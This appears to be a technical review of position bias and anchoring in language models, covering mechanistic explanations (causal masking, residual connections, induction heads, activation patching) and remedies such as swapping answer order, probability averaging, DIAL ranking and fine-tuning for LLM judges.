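Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that in a network made only of masked attention layers, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text and even when the attention weights are unequal. The proof assumes that the network's parameters stay within certain bounds.

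Many models also have a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens. One such encoding, ALiBi, lowers the score behind each attention weight by a fixed amount m for every token of distance. Within a single layer, distant tokens therefore get less weight. Over many layers, early tokens still accumulate influence, and Wu and colleagues show that the two tendencies produce a peak roughly this many tokens before the end:

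distance of the peak = number of layers / (e^m − 1)

If m is 0.5, the peak is about 15 tokens back in a 10-layer network and 46 tokens back in a 30-layer one. Adding layers moves the peak towards earlier text, while a stronger penalty on distance moves it towards later text. RoPE, the position encoding in Llama and Qwen models, has a similar but weaker effect.

Trained models don't show the collapse onto the first token that the theorem predicts. Text at both ends of the prompt usually has more influence than text in the middle. Performance follows a similar pattern, called "lost in the middle", in which models make better use of information near the start or end of a long prompt.

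The theorem leaves out residual connections, which keep part of each token's information in place by adding its previous values to each layer's output. The table shows each token's share of the influence on the last token if every layer keeps half of each token's values and takes the other half from equal-weight attention.

| Network | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, attention only | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
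| Two layers, half kept | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Ten layers, half kept | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The residual connections produce a small U-shape with two layers, but the first token dominates again with ten. Keeping a fixed share in every layer therefore only delays the collapse onto the first token.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) proves that the outcome depends on the total mixing over all layers. If the share taken from attention is 1/2 in the first layer, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, the total never exceeds 1. In the three-token example, the last token's share then never falls below about 0.47, however many layers follow.

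Real models have a limited number of layers, so in practice each position's influence depends on how much mixing happens in those layers. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured this mixing in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and used it to predict the influence of each position. They compared the predictions with measured influence, which is how much a small change to each token changes the probability of the predicted next word. The error is the average distance the predicted influence would have to move along the prompt to match the measurements, as a share of the prompt's length. It averaged 0.09 over 30 combinations of model and text collection, compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual connections and 0.60 for one that keeps half in every layer.

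The team also strengthened or weakened the attention part of six models. In all 24 comparisons, their theory correctly predicted whether primacy and recency would increase or decrease. This is better evidence of a cause than the close fit alone.

These predictions use measurements from trained models, so they can't show whether the U-shape comes from the design or from training. Chowdhury's evidence is more direct. An untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model already had a U-shaped pattern of influence, with or without RoPE, and so did untrained GPT-2 models. In Qwen2, peak influence was about 100 times the lowest before training and about 1,000 times afterwards, so ordinary pretraining did not flatten the curve.

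*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) shows mathematically that neither the mask nor residual connections alone force every network into the U-shape. The network's parameters also matter, and training changes which positions gain or lose influence. A model may still retrieve a fact correctly from the middle of a prompt even if that position has relatively little influence, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and performance to future work.

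### How the training task changes position effects

Wu and colleagues tested the role of training data with small networks that had to find an item in a list of eight and report its label. When the correct item was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, the trained networks still favoured early positions, and this preference was stronger in deeper networks. The U-shape appeared only when the correct item was always first or last during training and the network had a positional encoding. Without the encoding, a masked network learned to favour the start but not the end.

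Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, also trained models from scratch, but on tasks that psychologists use to study human memory. Two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters read lists of 64 nouns. In one task, they had to repeat all the nouns in any order, and in another, only the last one to seven nouns.

| Training task | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeat the whole list | Nearly perfect recall, usually starting with the first nouns |
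| Repeat the last few nouns | Better recall of nouns near the end |
| Both tasks | U-shaped recall in GPT-2, and nearly perfect recall in Llama, which started from either end |

The recency effect follows from the second task, which requires the last noun every time but the seventh from last only occasionally. The primacy effect is more surprising, because the first task gives equal weight to every noun. It is also milder than the word "primacy" suggests, since the models still remembered the later nouns but tended to begin with the early ones.

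To find the cause of the primacy, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of network to repeat whole lists. A recurrent network, an older design that processes tokens one after another, also started with the first nouns. T5, which lets every token in the input list use information from later tokens as well as earlier ones, was about equally likely to start anywhere in the list. This suggests that left-to-right processing causes the primacy, although T5 also differs from the other networks in other ways.

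The team then switched off attention in the layers where the first token was an attention sink, meaning it received very high weights regardless of its content. Recall of whole lists got worse, most of all for the first noun, and recall was no longer U-shaped in the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks. Recall of the last few nouns hardly changed. Switching off attention in whole layers is crude, but general damage to the network would probably have harmed recall of the last nouns too.

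Primacy can also arise without attention. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, found U-shaped recall in Mamba models, which have no attention and instead update a running summary of the text. Some parts of this summary fade very slowly. Disabling some of these parts sharply reduced recall of the first item, while disabling the same number of random parts made little difference. Mamba and masked transformers both process text from left to right, which fits the comparison with T5.

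### Copying from earlier in the prompt

Position effects concern how strongly a piece of text influences an answer, but anchoring and assimilation also require the answer to move towards that text. The best-studied mechanism that could cause this movement is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If a prompt contains "Mrs Okafor" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely to come next.

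*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers do this together. The earlier head adds information to each token about the one before it, so "Okafor" is marked as following "Mrs". When the model reaches the second "Mrs", the induction head uses that information to attend to "Okafor" and raise its probability as the next token. The pair works for any two tokens, including ones that never appeared together in training.

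Olsson and colleagues also propose a looser version that matches similar tokens instead of identical ones and produces something similar to what followed. This could explain how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. After several labelled reviews, the word "Label:" at the end of a new review would make the model more likely to output one of the earlier labels. For small attention-only networks, they have strong causal evidence that induction heads produce most of this learning. For large models, their evidence is mainly that the heads and the ability to learn from the prompt appear at the same time.

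Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested this copying in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, repeated a word from the middle of the list and measured the probability of the word that had originally followed it. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, this probability was 0.42% with the strongest induction head disabled and 0.02% with the strongest 100 disabled. In Mistral, it fell from 4.3% to 1.4%. Disabling random heads usually had no such effect and often raised the probability. Llama-3.1 hardly favoured the following word even with all its heads active.

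These tests used lists of words, so the role of induction heads in numerical anchoring remains a hypothesis. The hypothesis is most plausible when the prompt repeats a format. If a document's history contains "Score: 3.9" and the model's answer begins with "Score:", an induction head can match the repeated "Score:" exactly and would favour 3.9. The sentence "The slot machine stopped on 64" has no such match with a question about Gandhi's age, so only the looser kind of copying could apply, perhaps by treating any earlier number as a candidate when the answer must be a number.

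### Tracing an anchor through the network

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* is the most detailed attempt to find which parts of a model carry an anchor's influence. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman ran the test described earlier, which has 100 questions with nine options each and uses slot-machine numbers as anchors, on base and tuned versions of one Qwen and one Llama model.

#### The signal they traced

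The researchers first reduced each answer to one number:

logit difference = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor's option

Suppose the correct option's logit exceeds that of the anchor's option by 3 when X's replace the anchor and by 1 when the anchor is present. The anchor then reduces the odds in favor of the correct option from about 20:1 to about 2.7:1. The table shows the average change the anchor caused in each model.

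| Model | Low anchor | High anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | −1.28 | −2.29 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | −3.69 | −7.10 |
| Llama, base | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | −0.78 | −1.41 |

A fall of 2.29 in the logit difference divides the odds by about 10, while a fall of 0.12 divides them by 1.13. Instruction tuning increased the change in both families. But the logit difference is an imperfect measure of anchoring, because it also falls when the correct option becomes less likely for an unrelated reason. Its rank correlation with the shift in the model's average estimate ranged from 0.75 for base Llama to 0.18 for tuned Llama, both with high anchors.

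#### What patching does

A network's internal values for a particular prompt are called activations. Patching means replacing some activations from one run with those from another. The researchers ran the control prompt, kept the activations in a chosen part of the network (a circuit) and replaced all the others with activations from the anchored prompt. If the model still answers as it does without an anchor, the circuit contains the parts through which the anchor normally acts. They measured success as

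share recovered = (D with the circuit kept − D anchored) / (D control − D anchored)

where D is the logit difference. With the values of 3 and 1 from the example, a circuit that gives a difference of 2.8 recovers (2.8 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 90% of the signal.

Testing every possible circuit would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how much each part of the network contributes, ranked the parts, and built circuits from the top of the ranking down. The circuits ranged in size from 0.1% of the network to all of it. They did this once with whole components, such as attention heads, and once with the connections between components. The final score is the area under the curve of recovery against circuit size, so it is higher when small circuits recover more.

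| Parts in the circuit | Score across models and anchors |
|---|---|
| Connections, best ranking method | 0.915 to 0.971 |
| Whole components, either ranking method | 0.361 to 0.714 |
| Random connections | 0.250 to 0.328 |

A score above 0.91 is impressive, but it is possible even when a tiny circuit recovers much less than 91% of the signal. For example, a circuit that recovers nothing with 5% of the connections and all of the signal with 10% or more would score 0.925. In the study, circuits with 5% of the connections recovered between 41% of the signal (tuned Llama with low anchors) and slightly over 100%.

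The low scores for whole components suggest that developers won't find one "anchoring head" to remove. Part of the gap may come from selecting whole components rather than individual connections, because only some of a component's many connections may carry the anchor's influence.

#### Shared and unshared pathways

Low and high anchors mostly act through the same pathways. About two thirds of the connections in the top 5% were the same for both, and a circuit found with one kind of anchor scored 0.93 to 0.98 when tested on the other. The network therefore seems to process a number in the prompt through a general route, without separate mechanisms for raising and lowering estimates.

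Base and tuned versions of a model also shared about 65% of these connections, but their circuits were less interchangeable. In base Qwen with low anchors, the model's own top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the signal, while the tuned version's top 5% recovered 29%. The circuits transferred better with high anchors and when they included more connections. Instruction tuning thus seems to keep many of the connections but change which ones matter most, so a fix developed for a base model might fail after tuning.

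The pathways also lie at different depths, mostly in earlier layers in Llama and in middle to late layers in Qwen. Huang and colleagues describe anchoring as shallow based on one Llama model, but that description doesn't hold for every model family.

The circuits show where the signal travels, but not what the network does with it. The multiple-choice format makes this harder to work out, because the anchor is also one of the nine options. If the slot machine stops on 64 and option C is 64, the model could favour C just because the number appears twice. Such copying might use different pathways from those a model uses when it writes an estimate freely. Researchers could test this by removing the anchor from the options and checking whether the same circuits still carry its influence.

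#### Attribution to parts of the prompt

*Anchors in the Machine*, by Valencia-Clavijo, measures how parts of the prompt affect the answer instead of examining the network's internals. Valencia-Clavijo divided each prompt into four fields: the scene with the wheel, the higher-or-lower question, the request for an estimate and the anchor itself. Each field can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. For each combination, the study computed the log-probability of every answer from 0% to 100%. The anchor's contribution to an answer, called its Banzhaf value, is the average change in that answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to each of the eight combinations of the other three fields.

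The six small models mostly gave higher estimates after high anchors, but the high anchor didn't always make a larger contribution than the low one. Estimates and contributions agreed best in Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B. Some disagreement is expected because the study averages the contribution over all 101 answers. If an anchor of 65 made high answers more likely and low answers less likely by the same amount, its average contribution would be zero even though it raised the estimate. The attribution therefore adds little evidence about how anchors work, and Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about the models' internal processes.

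### What the mechanisms explain

The causal mask plausibly explains why the first answer in a comparison would have more influence on a model's verdict. But that influence should make the answer's faults count for more as well as its merits, so the model would favour the first of two good answers and the second of two bad ones. To favour the first answer regardless of quality, the model must also have learned to prefer whichever answer influences its verdict more.

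The causal mask also can't explain why Gemma-3-27B favours the last score level in a rubric and GPT-OSS-20B the first, since both process text from left to right. Residual connections, positional encodings and training could each shift the preference towards either end. Nobody has yet predicted a judge's preferred position from its architecture alone.

Copying fits several cases of assimilation well. It would produce both GPT-3's tendency to repeat the last label in its prompt and the close match between the error counts that models read and those they report. It fits GPT-4.1's scores for the piece of creative writing poorly, because they hardly depended on the value of the earlier score.

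For numerical estimates, copying the anchor in some calls could look like a partial shift toward it in every call. Suppose a model would say that Gandhi died at 78, but after reading "64" it answers 64 in 20% of calls and 78 in the rest. Its average answer falls to 75.2, even though it never gives an answer between 64 and 78. A compromise would instead raise the probability of values in between, such as 74 or 76. Distinguishing the two explanations requires the distribution of answers, because an anchoring index based on averages can be the same for both.

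Contrast is the main effect that remains unexplained. An attention head that copies earlier verdicts should make a model more likely to accept a proposal after accepting the previous one, but Li and Ding's three judges became less likely to do so, so something else must have outweighed any copying. Attention lets a model compare a proposal with earlier ones, but it doesn't determine whether a strong proposal should make the next one look better or worse.

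Researchers could use patching to help test whether the contrast comes from the previous proposal or the previous verdict. They would give an open model a list of proposals, replace the activations of one or the other with those from a different run, and see which change removes the contrast. They would first need an open model that shows the same effect, because neither the judges in Li and Ding's study nor the strongest models of late 2026 have public weights.

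### How training builds the mechanisms

Training and prompt processing aren't separate sources of bias, because training builds most of the mechanisms that process the prompt. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and that the ability to use earlier text to predict later text improves sharply at the same time. An untrained network already has the causal mask and a U-shaped pattern of influence, but it can't meaningfully be anchored because it doesn't yet produce estimates.

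According to the habit-of-relevance explanation, models learn from text to treat nearby numbers as informative. Attention and copying could be how they do this. Training on text in which earlier numbers often predict later ones would tend to strengthen connections that carry numbers forward. Those connections would then also carry an irrelevant number, such as one from a slot machine, unless the network had learned to block it.

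OLMo uses the mask throughout, while T5 processes its prompt without it. This is also one of the design differences that complicate Itzhak and colleagues' comparison of base models.

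## Which remedies work and where they fail

The surest remedy is to leave the irrelevant number or neighbouring item out of the prompt. That isn't always possible, since a model comparing two answers has to see both, and a model acting as a buyer has to read the seller's offer. Developers have therefore tried telling the model to ignore the cue, making it reason for longer, adding or rearranging material in the prompt, correcting its verdicts afterwards and retraining it.

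### What counts as success

A remedy works if it brings a model's answers with the cue closer to its answers without the cue, and doesn't make them less accurate. Accuracy matters because a judge that gave every essay 3 out of 5 would be immune to anchors but couldn't tell good essays from bad ones.

Comparing a high anchor with a low one misses any shift that both cause, so two measures are needed:

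effect of the anchor's value = answer after high anchor − answer after low anchor

shift common to both anchors = average of those two answers − answer without an anchor

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, GPT-4's average answer to one question was 6.0 without an expert's hint, 9.0 after a low hint and 11.7 after a high one. The answers after the two hints differed by 2.7, and their mean was 4.35 above the answer without a hint. A remedy that made the model answer 10.35 after either hint would remove the first effect but leave the second unchanged. The warning that Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 had nearly this result. The value of the earlier score no longer affected the summary's score, but the summary still scored almost half a point lower.

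### Telling the model to ignore the cue

Lou and Sun's 2024 study is an early test of such instructions. It uses questions from a game in which people predict things like next Sunday's temperature. For 12 of them, the prompt could include a low or a high prediction attributed to an expert. Lou and Sun tried four changes to the prompt with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They asked the model to write a chain of thought, to state general principles before reasoning, to review its own reasoning, or to ignore the expert's answer.

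The table shows the average anchoring index over the 12 questions, calculated from the published differences.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Chain of thought | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Review of own reasoning | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Ignore the expert | 0.89 | 0.88 |

None of the four changes helped noticeably, and all raised GPT-4o's average. Following the hint is no longer a reasonable use of evidence once the prompt includes an instruction to ignore the expert. But that instruction may have backfired by emphasizing that the answer came from an expert.

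### Making the model reason for longer

Some psychologists attribute anchoring to fast, intuitive thinking that slower deliberation can override. If this also holds for language models, longer reasoning should weaken the effect. Kraishan tested this prediction in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* with 30 management scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases. The biases were anchoring, framing, confirmation bias, loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains), escalation of commitment (persisting with a choice because of what one has already invested) and the availability heuristic (judging by what comes easily to mind).

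Seven models from four families made 12,350 choices. They answered each version of a scenario ten times by picking one of 7 or 11 numbered options. The bias score is the change in the average option number caused by the manipulation, divided by the largest possible change. It is positive if the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's do. On an 11-option scale, a shift in that direction from an average of 5 to 6.6 gives a score of 0.16.

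Kraishan compared a reasoning model in each family with a counterpart that answered without reasoning. Kraishan also ran the reasoning models with limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, but these limits poorly predicted how much the models reasoned.

| Model | Reasoning tokens used, limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
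| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 reasoned for about the same length at every limit, and the last two models exceeded the lowest limit on average. Kraishan therefore related bias to the number of tokens each model actually used.

No model's biases reliably shrank as it used more tokens. In all four families, the reasoning model was slightly more biased than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the average difference of 0.031 could be due to chance (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). Anchoring, the only bias that ran in the same direction as in humans, averaged 0.163 and also did not reliably weaken with more reasoning.

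However, the study covered only a narrow range of reasoning amounts. Reasoning could be switched off only in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and neither used much when it was on. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario, so the result is weak evidence about much longer reasoning.

Instructing the models to restate every number before answering did slightly better, reducing anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios. The average reduction was only 0.015, which leaves about nine tenths of the effect, and anchoring increased in one model, DeepSeek-V3. The result narrowly misses statistical significance (p = .057), but with only five scenarios, a two-sided sign test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = .063 even when all five agree. The instruction is easy enough to add that it deserves a larger test.

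#### Why other studies favour reasoning models

Reasoning models did better in several of the studies described earlier, but the tasks differed. The SynAnchors questions have factual answers, which a model may be able to recall or work out, whereas there is no correct value for a marketing budget. In the negotiations studied by Takenami and colleagues, reasoning helped most when the buyer knew that the opening price was inflated and so had a reason to discount it.

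The reasoning models in SynAnchors were much larger than most of the other models tested, so their greater knowledge could explain part of their advantage. Kraishan compares models within the same family, which removes much of this difference, and for Claude and OpenAI compares the same model with reasoning on and off.

How resistant a model appears also depends on the measure. Kraishan cites a study by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, resisted framing better than other models but had no similar advantage on other biases. If a study looks only for shifts in the human direction, a model with a score of −0.3 appears resistant, even though irrelevant wording shifts its judgments as much as those of a model with a score of 0.3.

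#### Chain of thought and position bias

Reasoning can also increase position bias. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between two investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. They estimated how much being listed first added to a portfolio's logit and how much each percentage point of expected return added. They repeated this for four small models with a prompt that asked for an explanation before the choice.

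Dividing the position term by the effect of one percentage point of return gives the extra return needed to offset the advantage of being first, if the risk penalty stayed the same.

| Model | Position term, direct answer | Position term, chain of thought | Equivalent return, direct answer | Equivalent return, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 points | 14.4 points |
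| Ministral-3-8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 points | 8.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 points | −1.9 points |

With a chain of thought, all four models responded more strongly to expected return, but their response to position grew even more. For Llama, being first had as much effect as an extra 14.4 percentage points of return, although the portfolios' returns ranged only from 2% to 18%. Qwen's reversal is less certain because its position term without reasoning also changed sign, to about −0.99, when the researchers drew the portfolio pairs at random.

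*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also finds that chain of thought makes severe position bias more common. It suggests this happens because a judge that has written one line of argument settles on the matching verdict. When GPT-4o scored single answers, chain of thought reduced the standard deviation of its probability distribution over scores from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. A slight initial preference for one position could become a firm verdict in the same way.

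Removing the chain of thought can make a judge much less accurate. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o did slightly better without it (90.5% against 88.6%) on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

### Changing what the model sees

#### Hints on both sides

Lou and Sun's most successful remedy was to show GPT-4 both expert hints at once. The table gives GPT-4's average answers to four of the 12 questions. The prompts with a single hint also asked for a chain of thought.

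| Question | No expert hint | Low hint | High hint | Both hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| 12 | 3,078 | 2,695 | 3,738 | 3,078 |
| 11 | 16.0 | 19.5 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| 16 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 11.7 | 10.0 |

On eight of the 12 questions, including 8 and 12, the two hints pulled the answer in opposite directions and roughly cancelled out. On the other four, including 11 and 16, both hints pulled the answer upwards, and showing both left it about halfway between the two single-hint answers. The model seems to have averaged the hints rather than resisted them.

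Adding a balancing anchor is of limited use because the developer has to know roughly what the model would say without any anchor, and it is simpler to ask for that answer directly. Lou and Sun compare the answers with the one GPT-4 gave without a hint, not with what actually happened, so the remedy's effect on accuracy remains unknown. Jhang instead asked for several estimates, which adds no outside information, and the results were too uncertain to show a benefit.

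#### Personality prompts against threshold priming

In their follow-up study, Chen and colleagues tried to reduce threshold priming by giving the model a personality. Psychologists have linked some traits, such as openness to new ideas, to weaker biases in people. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write ten personality descriptions, for high and low levels of each of five standard traits, and added them to the grading prompt.

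They tested each personality in eight settings (four batch lengths at two levels of document quality) and counted the settings in which priming was weaker than without a personality.

| Personality | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High openness | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Low neuroticism | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Low conscientiousness | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
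| High agreeableness | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

None of the ten personalities was best for all three models. High agreeableness helped both Llama models in every setting but never helped GPT-3.5. Low neuroticism helped GPT-3.5 most often, in 6 of 8 settings, but that is easy to get by chance. If each setting were an independent coin flip, at least one of ten personalities would help in 6 or more of the 8 settings about 79% of the time.

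The Llama results are too consistent to dismiss in this way, but they do not necessarily mean that the personality improved the model's judgment. A careless persona (low conscientiousness) reduced priming in Llama more often than a careful one did. The study did not test accuracy, and a persona that made the model give most documents the same grade would also reduce priming. Before using a persona, a developer would have to compare the grades it produces with human grades.

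#### A fresh prompt for each item

Rating every item in its own prompt eliminates carryover, but it requires more calls (30 instead of one for Li and Ding's 30 proposals) and leaves the model without any standard of comparison.

Even a strong judge can be less accurate when it scores answers separately than when it compares them. On RewardBench, GPT-4o picked the right answer in 90.5% of pairs when it saw both answers together. When it scored each answer alone from 1 to 9 and the higher score counted as its choice, it was right on 84.0%. That figure uses only the most probable score for each answer and counts ties, which occurred in 17% of pairs, as half right.

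Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, recovers part of this loss. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1, and gives another answer the same two scores with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The most probable score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.1 and 7.4. Comparing these averages raised GPT-4o's accuracy with separate prompts to 88.0%.

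Separate prompts may not reduce a weaker judge's performance. Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3% with separate scores and at most 76.8% with both answers in one prompt. The study of judgment distributions suggests that only a strong judge can make good use of a comparison. Separate prompts also take fewer calls. Ranking ten answers takes ten calls, instead of the 90 needed to compare every pair in both orders.

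Adding the same marked examples to every prompt restores a standard without bringing back carryover. The examples will still pull scores towards their marks, but if the pull is similar for every item, it should distort rankings less than absolute scores.

### Correcting order effects in the verdicts

A developer can run each comparison in both orders, as in the swap test, and combine the results. This doubles the number of calls. Xu and colleagues apply the same principle when they balance the score levels in a rubric.

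#### Counting disagreement as a tie

A cautious rule accepts a winner only if it wins in both orders, and otherwise records a tie. Buchanan and Foster's experiment supports the idea behind this rule, that conflicting verdicts are usually a sign of a close pair. They counted how often seven open models, choosing between two portfolios, picked the same position in both orders, which means that position rather than content decided the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% of those where the model found the two portfolios about equally attractive.

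The rule still discards information about how strongly the judge prefers an answer. Suppose a judge prefers answer X with a probability of 90% when X comes first and 40% when it comes second. Its written verdicts conflict, so the rule records a tie, even though the average probability of 65% favours X.

In the judgment-distribution study, Llama-3.1-8B judged each pair in both orders. When the researchers combined its two written verdicts, counting a tie as half correct, its accuracy was 56.7% on RewardBench and 57.5% on MT-Bench. When they instead averaged its probabilities over both orders before choosing a verdict, accuracy rose to 73.1% on RewardBench and 78.1% on MT-Bench. The whole gain must come from pairs on which the verdict changed with the order, because the two methods give the same result on the others.

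Naming a winner for nearly balanced pairs produces some wrong verdicts that look as definite as the rest. On RewardBench, it raised the mean squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes, from 0.240 to 0.265. Reporting the average preference instead kept the accuracy at 73.2% and lowered the error to 0.222.

This method needs the judge's probabilities, which some providers don't reveal. In that case, a developer has to estimate them from repeated calls. Buchanan and Foster, for example, made 20 to 50 calls to Claude models for each pair or set of portfolios.

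#### Estimating the position term

Averaging probabilities keeps the right winner if the position term is the same size in both orders, but it understates the judge's preference. Suppose the quality gap is 1 in favour of X and the position term is 2. X's logit is 1 + 2 = 3 when it comes first and 1 − 2 = −1 when it comes second, so its chances of winning are 95% and 27%. Their average is 61%, but without position bias X would win 73% of the time. Averaging the logits instead gives (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, which is the quality gap.

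The difference matters when a developer combines many comparisons into a ranking. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses all the comparisons at once to estimate a score for each answer and a position term for each judge. The quality gap between two answers is the difference between their scores.

This method can work even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, always with the first-named answer first, and the logits for the first answer are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.0. The three quality gaps add up to zero, because each answer's score is added once and subtracted once. The logits add up to 1.5, which is therefore three times the position term, so that term is 0.5. Subtracting it from each logit gives quality gaps of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5.

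Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges that compared chatbots' answers in both orders. For five order-sensitive judges, they removed most of the data from one order, so that only 5% of the comparisons were swapped. A ranking that ignored order and the judges' identities became much worse at predicting human preferences, while DIAL's ranking remained stable. DIAL's ranking also remained stable after the team added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. Swapping a small share of pairs may therefore be enough for a ranking, which would eliminate nearly half of the calls.

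A ranking without position bias can still differ from human preferences. DIAL therefore uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the judges' shared ranking, and gives those comparisons more weight when the judges' verdicts fit them poorly.

The main weakness is the assumption that each judge has a single position term. In Liu and colleagues' decision model, order effects were mostly specific to the question. Such differences may largely cancel out in a chatbot ranking based on thousands of comparisons, but not in a single verdict, where running both orders remains safer. Li and Ding showed that shuffling long lists can bias comparisons between groups.

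### Retraining the model

Retraining could in principle remove a bias without extra calls to the model. Huang and colleagues tried this for anchoring by fine-tuning on answers given without anchors, but it reduced the effect of unrelated numbers only slightly. The results for position bias are better.

Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to choose portfolios according to a specified attitude to risk. They showed it each pair in both orders and penalized it for preferring either of two identical portfolios. They also penalized it when the logit difference between the first and second options did not reverse after the portfolios traded places. In the example above, the difference is 3 when X comes first. It should be −3 when Y comes first, but the position term makes it 1. The two differences sum to 4, which is twice the position term, and training pushes this sum towards zero.

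Before this training, the model split its probability between two identical portfolios about 58 to 42 on average. Afterwards, the split was no more uneven than 51 to 49 in both trained versions, on portfolios not used in training. Both versions also learned the intended attitude to risk almost exactly, so the correction did not interfere with the task.

As a small side effect, the more risk-averse version made circular choices in five of 120 sets of three portfolios, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. An earlier version trained without the two penalties made almost no circular choices and also had hardly any position bias. The penalties seem to have mattered more for the nearly risk-neutral version, which chose the first option 57.3% of the time after the earlier training and 49.9% after the new training. The new training also used more data, so the penalties may not account for all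 of the improvement.

Llama-3.1-8B was an easy starting point because it treated identical portfolios more evenly than the other 11 models tested, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite put nearly all their probability on one position. The test also used the same kind of short, numerical choice as the training, which is very different from judging essays. Other researchers train LLM judges for consistency, and Cai and colleagues cite FairJudge (2026) as an example.

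Changing the attention calculation could rule out some order effects. The tokens of each answer would use information only from the question and their own answer, and both answers would have the same position numbers. Swapping the answers would then not change the information available for the verdict, so the verdict could not depend on their order. It could still favor the label A or B. The model's accuracy might also fall, because the layout would differ from those in its training data and the model could compare the answers only when it reached the verdict.
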